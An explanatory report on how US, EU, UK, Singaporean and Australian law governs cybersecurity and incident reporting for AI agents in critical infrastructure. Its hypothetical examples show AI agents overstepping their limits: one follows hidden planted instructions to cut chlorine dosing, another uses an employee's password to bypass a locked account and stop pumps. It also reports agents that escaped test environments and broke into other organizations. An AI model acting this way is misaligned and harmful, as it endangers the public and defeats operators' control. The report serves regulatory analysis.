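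In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and skipped the required procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of the 2018 law. Some had never changed default passwords. The inspected systems may not be typical, but the figure suggests that a law with few inspections achieves little.

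### The incident-reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA, would apply across all 16 sectors. A covered organization would have to report an incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, an organization in one of the sectors would have to report if it is too large to be a small business or meets a test for its sector. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people and hospitals with at least 100 beds would have to report. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

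An incident would be reportable if it had at least one of four effects, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, summarize as:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a cloud provider.

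An incident could have to be reported even if the affected computer is not critical, such as when an agent at a power company exposes payroll records. At CISA meetings in June 2026, several participants said this would give the agency too many reports of little value. Others worried that if descriptions of many companies' unfixed weaknesses were collected in one place, a single breach could expose them all.

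The law offers some protection to those that report. As Fein and colleagues explain, regulators cannot base enforcement on the contents of a report, and a company doesn't give up legal privilege by filing one. The penalties for not reporting are also limited. CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the case to the Justice Department, but it can't use these powers against state and local governments. CISA could therefore do little to make a city water department report, even though the law would require it to.

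CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent a draft to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Such reviews can take 90 days, so this one could run until December 30. There was no public sign of a final rule in early December. The draft is not public, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, and its scope may differ from that of the 2024 proposal.

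### Whether an agent's own harmful action would count

Under CISA's proposal, a cyber incident does not need a human attacker. The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority", and the cause doesn't matter for the first three effects. Whether an agent's action qualifies therefore depends largely on what the operator had allowed it to do.

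If the water utility's agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction and cuts the chlorine dose to a dangerous level, the utility almost certainly has to report it. The utility probably also has to report a control incident in which the agent, with no attacker involved, uses an employee's password to get around a locked account and stops the pumps, because nobody authorized that use of the password and the disruption is significant.

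It is different if the utility has authorized the agent to schedule the pumps and the agent does it so badly that a district loses water. Because the agent was allowed to act, the event looks more like an employee's mistake than a cyber incident. The utility could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, even though the outage harms customers just as much.

If the agent uses the password but an engineer stops it before it does anything else, the event probably has no substantial effect and wouldn't be reportable under the new rule. Other operators with the same model would benefit from hearing about it, but they would have to rely on voluntary sharing, and it's uncertain whether the 2015 sharing law protects such a warning.

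CISA could reduce the uncertainty by including an agent as an example in the final rule. The reporting form it introduced in November 2026 does not obviously do so. Mascellino reports that the form covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and an agent that acts on its own fits none of these well.

A utility may also have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. CIRCIA excuses a company that has already sent another agency a substantially similar report, but the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize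 incident reporting* (2026).

### CISA's binding directives

CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a binding operational directive issued on June 10, 2026, tells civilian federal agencies how quickly they must repair software flaws. One of CISA's reasons is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a security update and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it.

Agencies set the deadline for fixing each flaw based on whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. If the first three are true and the attacker would gain total control, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws have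 longer deadlines, and some can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Agencies had until December 7, 2026, to adopt the schedule.

The directive covers flaws with an entry in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. That list can include programming errors in an agent platform, but it usually doesn't include a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still run an agent that is easy to hijack.

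Private operators don't have to comply with the directive. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Chris Butera told AFCEA. The directive does bind federal agencies that run infrastructure themselves, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has its own hospitals. It may also affect some companies indirectly, because CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that operate federal systems. CISA recommends that everyone else follow the directive, and repeated that recommendation on November 30 in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

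The law firm Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and worries that people will mistake them for a standard for every organization. They would be hard to meet in a power plant that cannot restart its controllers for months. But the grid rules are much slower. They give a company 35 days to evaluate a new security update, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. An attacker's agent needs far less time. A plant that can't install an update quickly can often disconnect the system from the internet, which also changes the deadline under the directive.

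### The dispute over mandatory requirements

Cairncross gave the administration's best-known warning against regulation on October 1, 2026. He said that once the government gets directly involved in AI, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse and would slow innovation. As evidence that cooperation works, he said that coordination across infrastructure sectors was improving. He also said that engineering work to improve awareness of AI systems had grown tenfold since July, when OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into another company. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), which reports his remarks, includes no figures to support either claim.

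His warning was about government control over AI development, so it is weak evidence against security rules for a water utility that uses AI. Two days earlier, he had urged chief executives to monitor the agents in their infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He also supports CIRCIA, which makes incident reporting mandatory.

One of the better arguments against mandates is that rules take years to write and can be out of date when they arrive, while agencies can revise guidance much faster. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, companies still have no final rule, and the grid standards assume that a company's important computers are on its own premises. A detailed rule on agents written in 2024 would have missed much of what operators now need to control.

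Rules can also draw effort away from security. An engineer who has to file four reports about one incident has less time to repair the damage, and a company that fears a penalty may stop looking for problems it would have to disclose. Even specialists in the CIP standards told a workshop for Texas power companies that compliance is not enough to make a company secure (RTO Insider, 2026).

Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, responds to the complaint about paperwork by arguing that AI can now do much of the compliance work, so duplicate rules matter less than they used to. This is plausible for filling in forms, but AI doesn't help a small utility pay for the equipment a rule requires. A regulator may also learn little from reports that one AI system writes and another reads.

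Supporters of mandates argue that decades of voluntary cooperation have not been enough. In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration credited voluntary measures with real improvements but concluded that the lack of requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". Congress reached a similar view on incident reporting after the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company SolarWinds, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The government had relied on companies to come forward and lacked a clear picture of the threats. Participation in CISA's automated exchange has fallen since 2020, which supports the view that voluntary cooperation is not enough.

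The economic argument for binding rules is even stronger. A utility pays the full cost of restricting an agent, but its customers bear most of the harm if it doesn't. A bank or power company that spends heavily on security also has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Advice doesn't change these incentives. For example, CISA's November alert on attacks by AI agents mostly repeats measures the agency has recommended for years, such as prompt security updates and least privilege, which many organizations had evidently not adopted.

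There is little direct evidence that mandates prevent attacks. NERC received only one report of a qualifying incident under its reporting standard in 2025, according to RTO Insider. This could mean that the grid rules work, that the definition of an incident is narrow, or that companies fail to notice attacks. The EPA's inspection results don't settle the question either, because the water systems were violating a weakly enforced binding law. Regulators can at least learn from audits what companies are doing. FERC's staff learned about AI tools' access because they had the authority to audit, whereas nobody checks who follows the joint guidance on agents.

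The two sides disagree less about rules for operators than they appear to. A short list of required results would avoid most of the objections to detailed rules. It could require operators to keep agents out of safety systems, give each agent its own account, and show that they can cut an agent off within minutes. These requirements would not limit what developers may build, and they would still make sense after several new generations of models. Small utilities would need money or shared services to comply, and Congress would have to give the EPA or another agency the power to enforce the rules for water systems.

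The administration is moving away from binding rules for now, although break-ins by agents have prompted bills in Congress. A June 2026 order created a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. On December 7, the White House told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share more threat information voluntarily, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The 2015 law that protects such sharing was due to expire four days later.

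## Binding rules in the European Union and other countries

The European Union requires by law much of what US agencies only recommend. None of its laws deals specifically with AI agents, but several can apply to the same agent because each binds a different company.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Operators and some technology suppliers | Since October 2024, through national laws |
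| AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems, developers of AI models | In stages; December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems in infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Since January 17, 2025 |

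### What NIS2 requires of operators

The European Union (2022) adopted the NIS2 directive to improve cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. National governments have to write the directive into their own law. Many missed the deadline of October 17, 2024, and the details differ by country. NIS2 covers most operators with at least 50 employees and some smaller ones.

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and lists ten kinds, including risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, staff training, access control and strong authentication. An operator also has to check whether its measures work and fix any shortcomings without undue delay. To control access and keep track of its equipment, a power company would need to know which agents it runs and what each one can access.

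The measures required by Article 21 must take account of the state of the art, so the required level of security rises as practice improves. A regulator could treat the spring 2026 guidance on agents as evidence of good practice, although it would also have to consider the operator's size and costs. Like the US grid standards, Article 21 leaves out the developer of the model behind a rented agent, because it covers only direct suppliers.

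Article 20 requires an operator's management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Its members can be liable if the operator breaks the rules, so they have a personal reason to ask what an agent can do. For the most important operators, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 23 requires operators to report significant incidents to their regulator or to a national incident response team, known as a CSIRT. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the operator or considerable damage to others. The operator reports in three steps:

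1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries.
2. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, it sends a first assessment of the severity, with any technical traces of an attack.
3. Within one month of the second report, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

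The CSIRT or regulator also has to respond, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the operator asks for it. CISA's playbook for AI incidents sets no deadline for a reply. Reporting does not increase an operator's liability, but the operator remains liable for whatever went wrong.

NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, without the "lawful authority" test in the proposed US reporting rule, so an agent that acts badly can cause a reportable incident even if it had permission to act. An agent that used an employee's password to get into a control system might also cause one, even if an engineer stopped it in time, because the intrusion could have caused severe disruption.

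Article 29 of NIS2 requires governments to ensure that operators can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, attack techniques and near misses within trusted groups. Near misses would include failed attempts to hijack an agent. Operators have to tell their regulator when they join or leave such a group. European companies have a clearer duty to report than American ones but weaker protection when they volunteer information. Unlike the 2015 US sharing law, NIS2 does not block customer lawsuits over shared information or set aside privacy and competition law.

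### When an agent counts as a safety component

The AI Act's strictest rules for infrastructure apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Banks' payment systems and hospital buildings are not in this category, although other parts of the Act cover credit scoring and medical devices.

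A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails. Lawmakers created the category because a failure could threaten lives "at large scale", according to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*. The recital describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. Software that serves only cybersecurity is not a safety component.

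The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls high-risk classification under the draft "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on that draft. In the electricity sector, the Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes systems that forecast demand, look for hackers, or warn the control room of a likely outage as one precaution among several. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

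These examples are hard to apply consistently. The Commission also excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, but one product could fit both that description and the high-risk one. Its supplier would have an incentive to choose the excluded description.

Agents that run a process are also hard to classify. An agent that sets the chlorine dose at a water plant fits the Act's definition, because its failure could poison people or expose them to germs. But it does not fit the recital, because the plant cannot function without dosing. The Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, so it would probably count a dosing agent too. If it did not, the law would regulate a backup alarm more strictly than the controller it monitors.

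### What high-risk status will require

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider's duties include quality management, technical documentation, record keeping and a conformity assessment, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, test the system against criteria set in advance, and update its risk assessment with data from real use. NIST recommends a similar cycle, but following it is voluntary.

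Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so the provider of a fast-acting agent would also need to limit its permissions.

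Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses, including through poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection fits this description, although the article does not use the term. The protection need only be appropriate to the risks.

The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. But an operator can accidentally become a provider, and take on the provider's duties, by changing a system's intended purpose. A power company would do this if it bought an office assistant and connected it to the switches that protect its grid.

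The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

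Under the amended law, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market by the new date generally stays exempt after the postponement ends, until its design changes significantly. A power company that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that would bind a competitor that installs one a month later. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's model with a newer version would end the exemption, but it should, because the agent may then behave differently.

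### Duties of product makers and banks

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, such as smart meters, industrial controllers and agent software that a company installs. Makers have to report any vulnerability in their product that an attacker is exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. They send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, using a platform that delivers reports to a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. Makers also have to inform affected users.

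The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as any "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions would probably qualify once someone has used it in an attack. By contrast, CISA's directive on software flaws depends on a public list that usually omits such weaknesses. But the Act generally does not cover services that run entirely in the supplier's cloud, unless a product needs them to perform its functions. An agent may therefore be covered when it comes with an industrial controller but not when it is sold as an online subscription.

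Banks follow DORA instead of NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting. Their contracts for technology that supports critical functions must give them the right to audit the supplier and a way to leave. A rented AI model probably counts if the bank relies on it for payments. European supervisors can oversee the most important suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including large cloud companies.

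DORA's deadlines are the shortest in EU law for this kind of incident. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The deadlines apply to accidents as well as attacks, so an agent that wrongly blocked thousands of payments could trigger them.

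### An agent that disconnects the wrong customers

An electricity distributor might use an agent to protect overloaded substations by disconnecting some customers. In this example, a software firm supplies the agent and a large AI company supplies the model it runs on. At 8 a.m. on a Monday in January, the agent misreads a maintenance notice as an overload and cuts off 30,000 homes. Engineers notice at once and restore power six hours later.

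NIS2 already requires the distributor to report such an outage, even though the agent had permission to disconnect customers. The outage almost certainly counts as severe disruption, although national thresholds vary. The early warning is due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 8 a.m. on Thursday. The software firm probably has nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody attacked its product and the product's security did not fail.

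After December 2, 2027, the agent would probably be a high-risk system, since its purpose is to protect the grid. The AI Act will then require a separate report if the outage is a "serious incident". This term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Engineers reversed this outage in six hours, so if nobody was harmed, the Act would probably not require a report. If a patient died because a breathing machine at home lost power, the software firm would have to report within ten days.

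| Who reports to whom | In December 2026 | After December 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor to the CSIRT or energy-sector regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | The same |
| Distributor to the software firm and the authority that supervises AI products | No duty under the AI Act | Immediately, if the incident is serious |
| Software firm to the authority that supervises AI products | No duty under the AI Act | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for irreversible disruption |
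| Software firm to the CSIRT and ENISA, if an attacker exploited its product | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix | The same |
| Model developer to the Commission's AI Office, if the model is among the most powerful and the incident is serious | Without undue delay | The same |

The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days are upper limits, and the firm has to report sooner if it establishes a link between its agent and the harm. Under the AI Act, a company that provides the AI system and already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Act does not name the equivalent laws, so a distributor that built its own agent could not be sure that its NIS2 report was enough.

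The agent's purpose also matters. If it disconnected the same homes because it misread a list of unpaid bills, it would probably not be a safety component, even though a patient on a breathing machine would face the same danger. NIS2 would still apply. It is the more dependable of the two laws for an operator because its duties depend on what happened rather than on how the supplier described the product.

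In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under several EU laws. Companies would no longer have to file the same facts repeatedly, but they would still have to work out which laws' definitions an incident met.

### The Commission's powers over model developers

The distributor and the software firm can do little about a dangerous flaw in a model they rent. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and these rules have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control over AI among the systemic risks. Most leading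 Western developers, but not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine developers just for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers. These powers matter because, according to a July 2026 EU action plan published by the Council of the EU, companies outside the EU develop most of the leading models.

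The first test of the powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped test environments in summer 2026 and broke into other organizations. Commission officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

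In early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the break-ins. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the central legal question. The exemption lets developers test a dangerous model, which they need to do to learn how dangerous it is.

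The Commission has at least two answers. First, the exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it may not protect later tests of that model. Second, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything inside the laboratory were exempt. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to models it has released, and that "development" refers to how it built them. The Commission's position seems stronger for a model already on sale than for one nobody outside the company could use.

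Timing may cause another dispute, because the duties were already in force when OpenAI's agents broke out in July, but the Commission's power to impose fines was not. Whatever the outcome for the two companies, a ruling that testing is exempt would leave the EU without AI-specific rules for a stage at which agents have already harmed outsiders, though ordinary computer-crime and liability laws would still apply.

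### The United Kingdom's unfinished bill

British operators still follow regulations from 2018, which give them 72 hours to report a serious incident. The government introduced a bill to update the regulations in November 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) sets out its provisions. The bill was still before Parliament in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

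The bill would require a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Operators would also have to report significant breaches of their systems that had not yet disrupted a service, such as an agent gaining access to a control system without using it. Reports would go to both the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The rules would also cover data centers and companies that manage other organizations' technology. Both would have to warn customers if an incident was likely to affect them.

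The bill would reach further into the supply chain than NIS2 does. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that regulators could designate critical suppliers, such as a company that sells chemicals to water utilities. The bill also covers companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances, equivalent to roughly 43,000 home car chargers running at 7 kilowatts each. This provision closes a gap, because a company that let an AI agent schedule those chargers could unbalance the grid without owning any part of it.

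In July, parliamentarians complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026). On October 19, the government proposed an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry. Another change would allow information to be shared abroad only with countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes partners. That would include the US and Australia but exclude Singapore and Japan, where the same agents may be in use.

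A House of Lords committee said in November that the bill still fell short of the security standards the country needs. The committee wanted broader rules, and regulators with enough staff to enforce them (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). By then the bill had been in development for more than five years, about as long as the US incident-reporting law and its unfinished rule.

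### Singapore and Australia

Singapore combines voluntary advice on agents with binding rules for essential computer systems. In October 2025, its Cyber Security Agency published a draft addendum on securing agentic AI for comment, to supplement its general AI security guidelines. The agency advises organizations to map an agent's work step by step and find the points where untrusted text could influence a sensitive tool. A water utility that did this would see how a supplier's email could affect the chlorine controls before it connected an agent to both. In January 2026, another Singaporean agency issued a voluntary framework on governing agents, which asks organizations to limit an agent's powers in advance and make specific people accountable for the agent.

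Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 requires owners of designated essential systems to carry out regular risk assessments and audits, and to report certain incidents within two hours of learning of them. The Act does not single out AI, but the owners' duties extend to any agent that works inside a designated system. Owners can raise an alarm within two hours, but they can rarely find out in that time whether an attacker, a bad instruction or the model itself caused the problem.

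Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is also in force and applies whatever technology an operator uses. Operators of many kinds of infrastructure must keep a written program for managing risks, including those from computers, staff and suppliers, and their boards must approve a yearly report on it. A power distributor with at least 100,000 customers would have to consider an AI agent's access to its switches if that access posed a material risk. In a serious cyber incident, the government can direct an operator to act and, as a last resort, step in itself.

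Australian operators have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on an essential service, and 72 hours to report less serious ones. But the law defines a cyber incident as *unauthorized* access, modification or interference. If the distributor's agent had permission to disconnect customers but chose the wrong ones, the distributor could argue that it had no cyber incident to report, whereas NIS2 would require a report of the same mistake.

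Australia has gone further than the EU in protecting companies that ask for help. When a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate about a cyber incident, legal changes made in 2024 generally bar the agency from passing that information on for regulators to use against the company. This protection resembles the regulatory protection in the 2015 US sharing law and has similar limits, but it does not expire.

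## The AI clearinghouse and the White House task force, June to December 2026

The US government's main new projects in 2026 relied on cooperation and imposed no requirements on private companies. They were a response to AI models that had begun to find software flaws faster than people could check and repair them, a change that earlier advice had not anticipated.

### When finding flaws became cheap

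Models such as Anthropic's Mythos now quickly find many coding mistakes that would let an outsider into a system, whereas a specialist might once have spent weeks looking for one. Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated reports of flaws were overwhelming them. They couldn't ignore the reports because some were surprisingly accurate. Many maintainers are volunteers, and operators of critical infrastructure depend on their code.

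Suppose two volunteers maintain a piece of software and have ten hours a week for it between them. If each report takes an hour to check, they can check ten a week, with no time left for repairs. If 60 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 50. But perhaps 40 of the 60 are duplicates, because several companies ran similar models on the same code, and half of the other 20 are false alarms. If someone else sorted the reports first, the volunteers would receive only the ten real flaws and could spend all their time on repairs.

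Attackers can use the same models to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit, or working attack code, within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches, the updates that repair flaws, came an average of seven days after exploits. An operator that installed every patch on the day it appeared would still be exposed for a week on average.

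### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It assigns tasks to federal agencies, most due within 30 or 60 days. According to the Federal Register text, the tasks depend on available funding, and nobody can sue the government for failing to carry them out.

The order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse must keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators take part voluntarily.

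The order directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including, "where appropriate", the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities. It does not specify how many operators should get access or who should pay. It also directs the White House budget office to look for grant money, but for applicants developing AI that detects flaws, and few rural hospitals are developing such AI.

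A small water utility writes little software, so it would probably use such a model to examine its own network. The model might find a pump controller that anyone can reach from the internet. It might also find 200 lesser problems, and the utility may have no security staff to fix them. Access to a model therefore helps most if someone also helps with the repairs. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said in June that the agency was ready for its part in the order. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand employees, including experts in AI security, had left the agency by then.

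### Contact with developers before a release

The order also created a voluntary process for models that could be dangerous in the hands of hackers. The government tests a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

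This lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have the model. How much it helps depends on how fast defenders can fix what they find. A cloud company can often repair its own service within days, but a power plant that has to wait for its next planned outage would gain little from a head start of a few weeks.

The order bars using these provisions to require a license or advance approval for new models. But developers may not feel entirely free to refuse. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security concerns and relaxed the restriction weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

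The benchmark was due by August 1, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, doubted that CISA could do its share of the testing. The agency had lost a third of its staff, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA can probably make up for CISA's reduced capacity in testing, since the NSA's director makes the final decision. It is less suited to choosing which water utilities or hospitals should get early access, because CISA has worked with them far more.

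### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. Its main platform is the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CISA already used to handle reports of flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE.

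Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check a piece of open-source software that decodes messages from sensors. The model finds a flaw. A manufacturer uses the same code in a device that monitors pumps, and a water utility owns several of these devices. Official descriptions suggest the following steps:

1. The bank reports the flaw through VINCE. Anyone can do this, either anonymously or with contact details if they want to join the discussions with vendors and researchers, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.
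2. Software merges the report with any duplicates. AI helps to analyze and rank it, and the result goes to the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's team for handling flaws.
3. Engineers from government and industry confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.
4. The software's maintainers learn of the flaw and write a patch, possibly with help from those engineers.
5. The manufacturer adds the patch to its pump monitor. The utility decides whether and when to install it.
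6. VINCE publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy.

None of these steps is mandatory. The maintainers may be too busy, the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device, and the utility may never learn that its monitor contains the code. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the program as a way to coordinate work rather than a requirement to make repairs. Civilian federal agencies do have repair deadlines, but those come from CISA's separate directive of June 10.

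Accounts differ on how the two systems fit together. Steptoe, a law firm, says VINCE refers reports to Gold Eagle. CISA calls Gold Eagle an additional source of reports for VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. An operator that finds a single flaw can still use VINCE, while Gold Eagle handles the large numbers of flaws that AI finds. Government and industry will also use Mythos and similar models to look for flaws.

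Gold Eagle is of limited use for problems with AI agents. Like CISA's directive, it is better suited to coding mistakes than to a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, which an ordinary patch can't fix. It is also not the place to report an attack in progress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, tells companies to keep reporting incidents through existing channels.

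### Management, members and results

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA. At launch, the administration did not say which agency would manage it day to day. CISA said in an August 14 fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle.

The administration also did not name the participating companies. Anthropic has said it will take part and has promised federal officials early access to its threat reports. Cairncross called open-source developers "important partners", but did not name them either.

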